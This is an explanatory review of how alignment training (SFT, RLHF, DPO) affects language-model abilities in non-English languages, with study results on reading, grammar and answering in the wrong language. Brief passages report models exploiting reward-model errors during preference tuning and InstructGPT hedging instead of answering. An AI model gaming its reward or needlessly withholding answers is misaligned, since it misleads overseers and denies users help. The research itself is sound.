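# Capability loss from alignment in non-English languages and specialized domains

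## What alignment training is and what counts as a lost capability

Alignment training comes after pretraining and makes a large language model follow instructions, match people's preferences and refuse harmful requests. It can also weaken capabilities the model already had. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax, a term that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used for alignment procedures lowering performance on tasks people care about. Most of the training data is English and general-purpose, so it is unclear how the training affects other languages, work in code, security, medicine, law, finance and science, and models already specialized for one field.

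### From text completion to an assistant

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous amount of text. This pretraining produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that follows the question "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?" Ouyang and colleagues show the same behavior in French. They asked GPT-3, the base model from which OpenAI built InstructGPT, for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, and it produced three more story requests. GPT-3 could clearly write French, but it tended to continue requests rather than answer them.

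In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes this as applying pretraining's loss function to different data. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors supplied answers to roughly 13,000 prompts. Recent recipes use far more examples and rely on other models for the answers. Lambert estimates that the SFT set of Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, has about a million examples, most of them synthetic, from models such as GPT-4o. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the recipe of the institute's later OLMo 3, lists 2.1 million SFT examples, including about 302,000 chats, 228,000 examples of tool use and 186,000 Python problems. SFT also teaches the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the model's.

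Preference tuning trains a model on comparisons, in which people or a judge model rank several answers to the same prompt, whereas imitation shows it one acceptable answer. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt across 33,000 prompts, and the reinforcement learning that followed used a further 31,000 prompts without human labels. Preference data no longer require human judgment. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that 125,000 of OLMo 3's preference pairs were made by having a large model, Qwen3-32B, write the "better" answer and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, write the "worse" one.

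Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 then add reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether, say, a mathematical answer is right. This stage mostly aims to improve the model's skills, and it complicates any comparison of the model before and after the whole pipeline.

### The preference objective

The classic form of preference tuning needs a reward model, a model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number for how much raters would like the answer. Developers usually make it from the SFT model by replacing the output layer, then fit it to the comparisons. If r(x, A) is the score of answer A to prompt x, the standard assumption is

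P(raters prefer A to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean a coin toss, and a lead of one point means that raters choose A about 73 percent of the time. Training then pushes the language model, written π, toward high-scoring answers while charging it for moving away from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as

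maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x) ).

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the model's answers to prompts from the training set. The second is the penalty. π_ref is the starting model, normally the SFT checkpoint, and the KL divergence is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over answers the trained model generates. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows when the trained model keeps producing answers that the starting model would hardly ever have given. The constant β sets how much the penalty counts against the reward.

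Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on, and without the penalty the model being aligned can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) add that a model with billions of parameters quickly finds shortcuts in the reward model, so its score rises while its answers get worse.

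In the best possible solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ), the old probability times a factor for reward. Suppose the starting model gives a blunt answer 90 percent of the time and a polite one 10 percent, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. With β = 1, the polite answer rises to about 23 percent. With β = 0.2, it rises to about 94 percent, which makes the blunt answer rare even though the model can still produce it.

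Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the solution so that the reward becomes β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), plus a term that cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. The model can then learn directly from the pairs. Each update raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse, with a stronger effect when the model currently ranks the two in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the penalty still enters implicitly through π_ref. One weakness is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so both can become less likely while the gap widens. Some developers therefore add a term that keeps the better answer probable in absolute terms.

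The methods also differ in who wrote the training text. In on-policy training the model learns from answers it has just produced, whereas SFT uses a fixed set written by others. SFT pulls the model toward that text even when the model gave it a low probability. On-policy training can only strengthen or weaken what the model already tends to write, which Lambert gives as the reason it keeps the model closer to where it started. DPO falls between the two, since its pairs are fixed but may have come from the model's own SFT version. Samuel and colleagues define fluent text as text that reads as though a native speaker wrote it, whether or not it is correct. The source of the training text matters for fluency because a model that never trains on clumsy text has less opportunity to learn to write that way.

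### Task vectors and merging

All of these stages end in the same thing, a changed set of weights, and one can treat the change as an object in its own right. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define a task vector as the trained weights minus the starting weights:

τ = θ_trained − θ_start.

If a weight was 0.50 before training and 0.56 after, its entry in the vector τ is 0.06. Adding a scaled copy of τ to the starting weights, θ_start + λτ, gives the starting model at λ = 0 and the trained model at λ = 1. At λ = 0.5, the example weight is 0.53. A negative λ moves the weights in the opposite direction from training. The models must have the same architecture so that each entry in τ corresponds to a weight in each model.

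Model merging combines several trained models into one without further training. Its general form, as in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), is the starting weights plus a weighted sum of task vectors:

θ_merged = θ_start + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

One vector might come from alignment training and another from training on Norwegian text or medical records. Their sum may not keep both skills, since two vectors can change the same weight in opposite directions, and Ilharco and colleagues choose the scaling factors by testing on held-out data. Companies also use merging in commercial models. Lambert cites Command A, which Cohere made by training specialist models and merging their weights. For several 2026 models, including Kimi K3 with its nine specialists, developers instead trained one final model on its own answers with guidance from the specialists. This is further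 training, so it doesn't count as merging here.

### Gone, withheld or restyled

A lower score after alignment training can mean that the model has lost the ability. For example, a base model might translate Swahili proverbs correctly when the prompt contains a few solved examples. If the ability is lost, the trained model gets them wrong with or without examples, however the prompt is worded.

A lost capability can also be one that the model still has but does not use for the user. The model may refuse outright or, less noticeably, hedge by qualifying its answer or deferring to a professional instead of committing itself. Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. It replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, listed the unknown factors, and said only at the end that the pumpkin might be obliterated. Ouyang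 and colleagues suspect that this happened because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one can know, and the reward model learned that preference.

The model may also do the task as well as before but present its answer differently. One of Lambert's sample answers to a question about sleeping better is a single sentence about regular hours, caffeine and a dark bedroom. Another gives much the same advice as a plan with headings and bullet points. A reader would accept either, but a scoring script that expects a short answer in a set place might reject the second.

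A withheld ability can be as useless to the person asking as a lost one, but it may come back with a better prompt or a little retraining, whereas a lost ability has to be taught again. A benchmark score alone is not enough to tell them apart. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) borrows a distinction from psychology between sensitivity, how well a judge tells two classes apart, and criterion, how readily the judge gives one answer over the other. For example, a model that sorts contract clauses into risky and safe might call more clauses risky after training. If it still rates the truly risky ones higher, its criterion has moved but its sensitivity is intact. If it no longer reliably rates risky clauses above safe ones, its answers have lost sensitivity.

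Even then, the information may survive inside the model. Laubrock tests for this with linear probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the correct answer from the model's internal states. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model can use it, because the classifier is what extracts the answer. Probe results are therefore better evidence against total loss than of a working skill.

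How often to expect each outcome depends partly on whether the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is disputed, is correct. It holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment teaches format and style. If so, most apparent losses should be answers the model is withholding or restyling. Lambert thinks the hypothesis is wrong as a general account, because post-training now teaches long reasoning and uses a growing share of computing power. He thinks the view that post-training mainly draws out what the model already learned best fits lighter training. That seems right, so findings about a small SFT run do not automatically apply to a heavily trained commercial model.

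### Tracing a loss to one stage

To attribute a capability loss to a stage of alignment training, one must compare the model from just before that stage with the model from just after it. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, chose their models for this reason. Their set includes Zephyr, whose developers released every step: the base model Mistral v0.1, an SFT version, and the final model after DPO. It also includes Llama 2 Chat, but Meta never released the SFT version, so only the combined effect of SFT and preference tuning can be measured. If SFT improves Korean reading and preference tuning damages it by the same amount, that measurement will show no change.

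Comparing the finished Zephyr and Llama 2 Chat models would be worse, because they differ in base model, SFT data, preference algorithm and source of feedback (GPT-4 for Zephyr, people for Llama 2 Chat). Any of these differences could explain why one is better at reading Korean. For example, its base model may already have been better at it.

Checkpoints from before and after training must also be tested the same way. Researchers often score a base model by the probability it gives to the letter of the right option, but score an assistant by the text it writes. Switching methods adds a difference unrelated to training. Lambert warns that formatting alone can take a model's score from 60 percent to nearly zero. He also reports, from the OLMo 3 project, that most post-training evaluations vary with a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 points even when the setup stays the same. A one-point drop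 on a single run is therefore weak evidence of a lost capability.

Any additional training changes the weights, so a loss after SFT may come from the content of the alignment data or simply from more training on a narrow set of texts. A control run helps distinguish these causes. Laubrock, for instance, adds 2,000 labeled examples to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* similarly starts from OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint and runs the preference stage on one part of its data at a time.

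### Why other languages and specialized fields are exposed

A model uses the same weights for every language and subject, so a training step that makes its English answers warmer also changes weights it uses for Swahili or case law. If the English answers get worse, the training loss rises and later steps correct the damage. But when the training data contains no Swahili, damage to the model's Swahili doesn't raise the loss, so training doesn't correct it.

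The KL penalty offers limited protection here because it is averaged over answers to the training prompts, so it doesn't measure drift on other kinds of prompts. The reward model has the same gap. InstructGPT's dataset was over 96 percent English, and OpenAI generally told its labelers to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge, though some used a translation service for simple instructions in languages they did not speak. Skipping these items helps keep out bad labels, but it also means that comparisons requiring a pharmacist or a Telugu speaker tend not to be in the reward model's training data, so the model extrapolates when it scores answers in those areas.

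Ouyang and colleagues tried to limit capability loss by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the model for still predicting pretraining text well. This term can protect performance in a language or field only to the extent that the pretraining text covers it.

Uncorrected drift is not necessarily harmful. English-only training can raise scores in other languages, perhaps because the habit of following instructions carries over. Specialized training can also erode safety, just as general alignment can erode specialized ability. A domain expert model, which is a general model trained further on the text or tasks of one field, may see no refusals during that training.

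## How English-dominated training changes task scores in other languages

Alignment training that is mostly in English can disadvantage speakers of another language in two ways, which researchers do not always separate. The model's score in that language may fall, or it may rise by less than the English score, which widens the gap between the languages. Suppose a base model answers 60 percent of questions correctly in English and 40 percent in Swahili. If training lowers the scores to 54 and 34, both languages lose six points and the gap stays at 20. If training raises them to 75 and 45, neither language loses anything, but the gap grows to 30 points. Only the drop in scores is an alignment tax, but the wider gap also matters because Swahili speakers benefit less from the training than English speakers do.

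### Two reading tests in nine languages

Ryan and colleagues tested nine models of about seven billion parameters each. Two were the base models Llama 2 and Mistral v0.1, and seven were aligned versions of these: Llama 2 Chat, and the SFT and final checkpoints of Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr. All nine are several generations old, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the researchers' explanation for the scores still matters.

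The researchers used two reading tests in Arabic, Bengali, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Russian, Swahili and Telugu. Belebele has 900 multiple-choice questions per language about short passages, which are the same in every language. For Belebele, the model's answer was the letter from A to D to which it gave the highest probability. In TyDiQA, the model reads a paragraph and has to copy out the words that answer a question. It is given one solved example first, and a trained classifier then checks whether its answer matches the reference.

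On Belebele, alignment raised most scores and never significantly lowered one. On TyDiQA, Tülu improved in six of the nine languages and Starling in most, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six. Every aligned model got worse in Bengali on TyDiQA: Llama 2 Chat by 12.7 percent, Zephyr by 9.7, Tülu by 8.2 and Starling by 0.8. Ryan and colleagues do not specify whether these are percentage points or relative declines.

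Tülu's Belebele score rose in all nine languages, including Bengali, while its Bengali TyDiQA score fell. Both tests require the model to understand a Bengali passage, but TyDiQA also requires it to write the answer as a short exact excerpt. A loss of Bengali comprehension is therefore unlikely to explain the drop. Training may have damaged the model's written Bengali or taught it to explain when the test requires an excerpt.

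The second possibility is plausible because it happened elsewhere in the same study. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat did worse than its base model at guessing a secret word from an English dialogue. The researchers found that its answers began with an explanation and hit the ten-token limit. When they allowed 100 tokens and used the model's own chat template, it did better than the base model. The Bengali scores don't rule out a similar problem.

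On Belebele, Tülu improved in every language, but it improved most in English, so the gap between English and the other languages widened. The aligned models similarly gained more in American English than in Indian or Nigerian English.

### What the "English" training data contained

To find out why Tülu and Zephyr differed so much, Ryan and colleagues ran two language-identification programs over both models' SFT data and discarded any message on which the programs disagreed. Tülu's developers had meant to build an English assistant, but 13.1 percent of their data was in other languages, compared with less than 0.1 percent of UltraChat, the SFT dataset behind Zephyr.

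| Language | Examples in Tülu's SFT data | Examples in UltraChat |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,146,844 | 1,458,969 |
| Korean | 23,293 | 4 |
| Russian | 9,137 | 13 |
| Indonesian | 3,761 | 3 |
| Bengali | 71 | 0 |

Most of Tülu's non-English examples (141,970) came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users shared, and were not included to make the model multilingual. Starling's SFT data also draws on ShareGPT, and Starling, like Tülu, improved in most languages. Bengali was nearly absent from Tülu's data and absent from Zephyr's, and both models got worse at extracting Bengali answers.

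This does not seem to be specific to English. 01.AI's Yi-6B-Chat was trained on instruction data almost entirely in Chinese. It did not improve significantly in any of the nine languages, and its TyDiQA score fell in a few. This would be expected if what matters is whether the training data cover a language, regardless of which language dominates them.

The explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it directly, and the released models differ in more than the languages of their data. Tülu's mixture also contains Flan, which turns older academic datasets into instructions, and training on these could by itself improve scores on a reading test. A controlled experiment would train the same base model twice, with and without the non-English examples. Starling's small decline in Bengali is also hard to interpret, since its developers never released their full SFT set and the number of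 Bengali examples in it is unknown.

### Preference tuning in one, five and 23 languages

The multilingual gains in these models came largely from SFT. To study preference tuning separately, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, started from Aya 23 8B, a Cohere model with pretraining and SFT for 23 languages but no preference tuning. They made four preference datasets from the same pool of English prompts, which they translated into the other languages. The first had 50,000 English prompts. The second had 50,000 split evenly among English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese. The third split 50,000 across all 23 languages, about 2,200 in each, and the fourth had 10,000 in each.

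They trained on each set separately with DPO and with RLOO, an online, on-policy method. In their version of RLOO, the model writes two answers to each prompt, a reward model scores both, and training makes the higher-scoring answer more likely and the other less likely.

GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model's answers with those of the original Aya 23 on 200 instructions per language, choosing the better answer or declaring a tie. On average across the 23 languages, the model trained with English-only DPO won 43.3 percent of comparisons, lost 40.6 percent and tied 16.1 percent. Because ties are possible, a win rate below 50 percent does not necessarily mean that the model did worse than the original. Wins minus losses is the more useful figure, and here it shows a small gain of 2.7 points.

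| Preference data | DPO: English | DPO: average of 23 languages | Online: English | Online: average of 23 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only, 50,000 prompts | +18.5 | +2.7 | +9.0 | +7.5 |
| Five languages, 50,000 prompts | +22.0 | +4.7 | +25.0 | +18.6 |
| 23 languages, 50,000 prompts | +8.0 | +9.9 | +16.0 | +16.0 |
| 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | +26.5 | +11.2 | +18.0 | +16.4 |

English-only DPO is the clearest case of unequal gains. It raised the English score by 18.5 points but the other 22 languages by an average of only 2.0. The overall average gain of 2.7 points is higher because it includes English. With 200 prompts per language, chance alone gives the 2.0-point gain a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the true gain could easily be zero. Online training on the same English prompts raised English by less but the other 22 languages by an average of about 7 points.

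Adding four languages changed the result much more. With online training on five languages, the 23-language average rose by 18.6 points, and the 18 languages missing from the preference data gained 19.4. A language can therefore benefit from preference tuning without appearing in the preference data. English also gained 25.0 points in this run, although its training set had only a fifth as many English prompts as the English-only set. The English scores are imprecise, though, since a score from 200 prompts has a standard error of about six points.

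Dang and colleagues suggest that online training transfers better because sampling the model's own answers helps it generalize beyond the training prompts. Their results are consistent with this, but performance in the largest online run deteriorated markedly after half a pass through the data. The researchers suspect that the model was exploiting errors in the reward model, and that more languages gave it more errors to exploit. The table shows the best checkpoint from each run.

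An average can also hide a decline in one language. After DPO on the largest set, the model won 39.5 percent of its Spanish comparisons and lost 50 percent, even though the training data included Spanish. A difference of that size in one language might be due to chance. The corresponding online model won more comparisons than it lost in all 23 languages, with margins ranging from 7 points in French to 36 in Hindi.

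These comparisons measure which answers a judge prefers, which is not quite the same as what the model can do. In a separate summarization test, the original model wrote 138 tokens on average, the best online model 171 and the best DPO model 234. GPT-4 tends to favor longer answers, so some of DPO's advantage there may be a change in style. The judge's instructions also asked for an answer in the user's language, so a model can win more often just by switching languages less.

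### A test for a multilingual alignment tax

Dang and colleagues also ran benchmarks that have correct answers, to check whether Aya 23 had lost any ability as its answers became better liked. On mMMLU, a set of translated exam questions, it scored 48.2 percent across 15 languages before preference tuning, 48.5 after DPO and 48.0 after online training. On MGSM, a set of grade-school math problems in seven languages, its score fell from 36.6 to 36.1 with DPO and to 35.1 with online training. Average scores on three commonsense reasoning tests stayed between 67.6 and 67.8.

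Math scores in some individual languages changed more than the averages. Online training lowered the Spanish score from 45.2 to 38.4, and DPO lowered the Japanese score from 12.8 to 8.4, while French and Chinese scores improved under DPO. MGSM has only 250 problems per language, so the Spanish drop amounts to 17 problems. Strict format requirements in the scoring may also account for some of the changes. The averages show little or no loss, but a modest loss in one language is still possible.

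A more important limit is that the exam and math scores could not have revealed the problem that Ryan and colleagues saw in Zephyr, because those two tests used only languages included in both instruction tuning and preference tuning. The original Aya 23 had already learned to follow instructions in all 23 languages, and the tested preference-tuned versions had trained on preference data in the same 23. The commonsense tests include some languages that Aya does not support, such as Swahili, but Dang and colleagues report only averages over all the languages, which could hide a loss in one of them. The results are good evidence that preference tuning causes little loss when the data cover the languages in question. They do not show how English-only tuning affects scores on the same benchmarks, or what happens to any single language that Aya does not support.

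Alignment training can cover a language without preference judgments made in that language. For *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained small reward models on 86,000 comparisons in English, and others on machine translations of the same comparisons into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They tested how often each model picked the better of two answers in those four languages. The English-trained models were more accurate on average in every language, by 2.6 to 6.0 points. The main exception was ordinary chat in Chinese, where they were 11 to 14 points less accurate than the Chinese-trained models.

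Hong and colleagues attribute the advantage to how the training changes the underlying model. They fed the reward models the same passages in five languages and measured how similar the internal states were. Training on English left these states closest to those of the original multilingual model, whereas training on Korean made the states for different languages most alike, which would make the languages harder to tell apart. The advantage may also have a simpler cause, since the English models learned from the original text and the others from machine translations.

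The researchers also used the reward models for preference tuning. They translated 10,000 prompts into each language, generated four answers to each with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and used a reward model to choose the best and worst for DPO. With the English-trained reward model, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose by up to 9.3 points, with the largest gain in Spanish. But the prompts and answers were in the target language, so these results do not show that tuning on English text alone would have been enough.

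### Low-resource languages and newer models

Results vary across studies of newer models and of languages with much less text. Instruction training helped in two Basque studies, but a comparison of grammar in 101 languages found lower scores after post-training at every resource level, including the highest.

Basque has about a thousandth as much text as English in Common Crawl, the web archive that supplies much of the data for pretraining. In the introduction to *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) write that English-focused post-training has widened the gap between languages. Their experiments instead tested whether it is better to teach Basque to a base model or to one already trained on mostly English instructions.

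Researchers adapted the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B to Basque, using the same corpus of about 3.5 billion Basque tokens and combinations of English and Basque instructions. The model that started from the instruction-tuned version did better, both on benchmarks and in a public comparison in which 1,680 participants gave 12,890 judgments. If English-focused training had done lasting damage to Basque, one would expect the base model to be the better starting point. However, training on the Basque text could have repaired an earlier loss, so the result does not rule one out.

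In the same experiments, training on Basque made the instruction-tuned models better at Basque but worse in English and Spanish. The models trained from the base version improved in all three languages, though they started from a lower level.

*In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) makes a more direct comparison, using Latxa, a family of models adapted to Basque. The base model had an average quality score of 2.98 when given only a request. With a few example exchanges in the prompt, it reached 3.99, and the instruction-tuned version reached 4.57. The examples produced nearly two-thirds of the improvement without changing any weights, so the base model could already do much of what the tuned one did. However, we cannot infer from this result what happens to a low-resource language in a model that has not been adapted to it.

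Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, covered far more languages with a much narrower test, which measures only agreement between a subject and its verb or participle. They compared base and post-trained versions of models from six families, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, on pairs of sentences that differ in one inflection. In one English pair, the correct sentence begins "Many details remain" and the incorrect one "Many details remains." A model is correct if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing yields 50 percent. The scores below are averages for the largest model in each family, with languages grouped by how much text they have in Common Crawl.

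| Tokens in Common Crawl | Languages | Base | Post-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 billion | 7 | 97.85 | 94.51 | −3.34 |
| 1 billion to 100 billion | 38 | 93.86 | 89.94 | −3.92 |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.21 | 79.00 | −4.21 |
| 10 million or fewer | 36 | 65.31 | 62.53 | −2.78 |

By this measure there was an absolute loss in every group, but the gap between the top and bottom groups did not widen. It went from 32.5 points to 32.0. Chen and Jumelet nevertheless conclude that low-resource languages pay the most, because they measure the loss as a share of what the model knew beyond guessing:

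proportional loss = (base score − post-trained score) / (base score − 50).

In Gemma 3 27B, the English score fell 3.0 points from 99.2, losing about 6 percent of its lead over guessing. The Hebrew score fell 7.9 points from 92.2, losing about 19 percent of its lead. Across Gemma 3's languages, the average proportional loss was 7.1 percent in the top group and 20.6 percent in the bottom group.

Both calculations are valid, but the change in points measures how many more mistakes a user can expect, while the proportional loss measures how much of a skill has disappeared. The proportional loss becomes unstable when a model hardly knew the language to begin with, because a small change is then a large share of a low starting score. Gemma 3's loss in the bottom group was 12.0 percent in the 12-billion-parameter model and 20.6 percent in the larger one, a difference that could be due to chance.

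Chen and Jumelet found stronger evidence that low-resource languages are fragile by comparing individual items. Among pairs that a base model got right with equal confidence, the odds that the post-trained model would get a pair wrong were 2.3 to 4.3 times higher in the bottom group than in the top group, depending on the model family. These odds leave out the items that post-trained models got right and their base versions had got wrong. Those gains explain how the bottom group could lose so many items and still have the smallest drop in average score.

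It is less certain that these lower scores reflect lost knowledge of grammar. The base models saw bare sentences, whereas the post-trained models saw them inside a chat template, so the comparison changed the format as well as the weights. English scores also fell, which a shortage of English training data can hardly explain. When asked directly which sentence was correct, the base models averaged 70.1 percent and the post-trained models 69.6. Gemma 4 lost 9.5 points when judged by its probabilities but only 2.1 when asked directly. Llama 3 and TinyAya scored close to chance on the direct question, so their scores had little room to fall, but the models that could do the task lost at most 2.7 points, and one improved slightly.

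To remind the models of the language, the researchers put a short sentence naming it, in that language, before each pair. The post-trained average rose from 78.3 to 80.6, but the base average rose almost as much, from 81.9 to 84.0, so most of the difference between them remained.

The losses also varied widely between model families. On the proportional measure, TinyAya, which Cohere designed for broad language coverage, lost 1.4 percent on average, while Gemma 4 31B lost 30.9 percent. TinyAya lost 4.4 points in the best-resourced languages and only 0.3 in the least-resourced ones, which makes it harder to credit its multilingual design for the small average loss. Chen and Jumelet could not isolate a cause because none of the developers has disclosed enough about its post-training. To find the cause, they propose applying different post-training recipes to one base model.

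## Answering in the wrong language

A model can understand a question in Korean and still answer it in English. Multiple-choice tests such as Belebele cannot detect this. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "language confusion" for answers that are wholly or partly in a language the user did not ask for. Language confusion differs from code-switching, in which bilingual speakers naturally mix languages.

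A model can use the wrong language for a whole answer, a line or a single word. When asked in Japanese for an article about rowing exercise, Llama 3 70B Instruct wrote it in English. Mixtral 8x7B started explaining the uses of oil in Chinese, then switched to German mid-sentence. Command R put the English word "would" into a Korean sentence about safe websites.

### How one English word gets in

At each step of writing, a model gives every token v in its vocabulary a score z. The software converts the scores into probabilities:

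P(v) = exp( z_v / T ) / Σ exp( z_u / T ), summed over all tokens u.

T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. Many systems then use nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, rescales those probabilities to sum to 1, and uses them to draw one token at random.

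Marchisio and colleagues give an example with five candidates to follow "the quick brown": "fox" (score 0.75), "dog" (0.20), "cube" (−0.10), the Chinese word for fox (−0.20) and "after" (−0.30). At temperature T = 1 and sampling threshold p = 0.75, the first three have a combined probability of 73 percent. This is just below the threshold, so the Chinese word is also included, with a 16 percent chance of selection. At T = 0.5, the first three reach 85 percent and the Chinese word is excluded.

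In real answers, the wrong language is usually English, because most of these models saw far more English than anything else in training. An English word that fits the meaning of a Chinese sentence can keep a sizable probability, especially where no Chinese word is much more likely than the others. The researchers examined 15 Chinese answers from Command R and found nine confusion points, the positions where the first token in the wrong language appears. At one of them, "called" was only the third most likely token but had a 22 percent probability. On average, 3.56 tokens remained after the nucleus cut at a confusion point, compared with 1.61 elsewhere. Nine points from one model is a small sample, but the pattern is consistent with the arithmetic.

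As expected, Command R also mixed in stray English words more often at a higher temperature. Among its answers in non-Latin scripts with every line in the right language, 97.2 percent had no stray English words at temperature 0. At temperature 1, the figure was 86.5 percent in the paper's table and 83.5 percent in its text.

However, a low temperature helps only if the model's most likely token is in the right language. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined confusion points in Qwen3-8B, using data chosen to trigger them. The top token was in the wrong language 56.74 percent of the time, so always picking it would not have prevented those switches. A token in the right language was among the top three 99.29 percent of the time, so the paper proposes blocking tokens from unwanted languages during generation, without changing the model's weights.

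One wrong word can change the rest of an answer because the model conditions each new token on what it has already written. English words mostly follow English words in its training text, so one English word makes another more likely. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, tested this in Llama 3 8B. At each point where an answer switched to the wrong language, they replaced the token with the one that a multilingual-tuned version of the model had produced. The share of answers with every line in the right language rose from 36.5 to 68.9 percent, so changing one token fixed about half of the faulty answers.

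A model that answers in the wrong language may switch to one other than English. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) studied unlearning, which trains a model to forget chosen material. After unlearning in English only, Qwen2 answered mostly in Chinese regardless of the question's language, while Llama 2 did not switch.

### The line-level and word-level pass rates

Marchisio and colleagues built the Language Confusion Benchmark to measure the problem in 15 languages. It has 2,600 monolingual prompts, where the user writes in the language the answer should be in, and 4,500 cross-lingual ones, where an English prompt asks for an answer in another language. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) still uses it. The two main measures are

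line-level pass rate = answers with no wrong-language line / all answers

word-level pass rate = answers with no wrong-language line or word / answers with no wrong-language line.

A language-identification program checks every line of more than four words. The test for individual words depends on the script. In Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Chinese answers, it looks for English dictionary words. In languages with Latin script, it looks only for characters from outside that script, so it misses an English word in a French answer.

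Suppose a user asks in Russian how to make tea and gets this answer:

> Сначала вскипятите воду и прогрейте чайник.
> Затем добавьте две ложки tea и залейте кипятком.

The answer's first line tells the user to boil the water and warm the pot, and the second to add two spoons of "tea" and pour on boiling water. Both lines are recognizably Russian, so the answer passes the line test, but it fails the word test because "tea" is in English. Its line-level pass rate is 100 percent and its word-level pass rate is 0 percent. If the answer also had a third line in English, "Let it steep for five minutes," it would fail the line test. Its line-level pass rate would then be 0 percent, and it would be excluded from the word-level calculation.

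The word-level pass rate can therefore mislead on its own. A model that answers 99 of 100 Arabic questions in English, and the other in Arabic with no English words mixed in, has a word-level pass rate of 100 percent.

### What English-only tuning did

The models differed sharply in the 2024 results, which were based on answers cut off at 100 tokens. Marchisio and her coauthors worked at Cohere, which makes the Command models.

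| Model | Line-level pass rate, monolingual | Line-level pass rate, cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Instruct | 48.3 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 46.0 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0 | 81.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 73.0 | 69.0 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| Command R | 98.6 | 68.1 |
| Command R+ | 99.2 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 92.4 |

Llama 3 passed 98.3 percent of the time in Spanish, 31 percent in German and never in Korean. Llama 3.1 almost eliminated the monolingual problem, so these scores reflect how developers trained certain models rather than a lasting limit of the technology.

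Across Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese, Llama 2's average rate of responding in the correct language fell from 98.5 percent in the base model to 6.0 percent in the instruction-tuned version. Llama 3's average fell from 94.7 to 12.1 percent, while Command R's rose from 85.9 to 99.6 percent. These rates measure only the language of the text, so a base model can score well without giving a useful answer.

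Base models switch languages too, so alignment training is not the only cause. Command R's base version passed 71.1 percent of the time in Chinese and 69.4 in Indonesian. When given an instruction in another language, it often translated the instruction instead of following it. Adding five solved examples to the prompt, none in the language being tested, raised its average across all 15 languages from 86.2 to 99.0 percent. The model could already write these languages, and the examples showed it what the task was.

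To test the effect of English-centric tuning directly, the researchers trained the Command R base model on public English instruction data and then on English preference data. They repeated both stages with multilingual data making up 10 percent of the SFT set and half of the preference set.

| Training of the Command R base model | Monolingual, lines | Monolingual, words | Cross-lingual, lines |
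|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 98.7 | 1.1 |
| English SFT | 77.8 | 96.2 | 78.3 |
| English SFT, then English preference tuning | 74.3 | 90.9 | 85.7 |
| Multilingual SFT | 98.3 | 95.5 | 78.2 |
| Multilingual SFT, then multilingual preference tuning | 98.9 | 93.4 | 89.4 |

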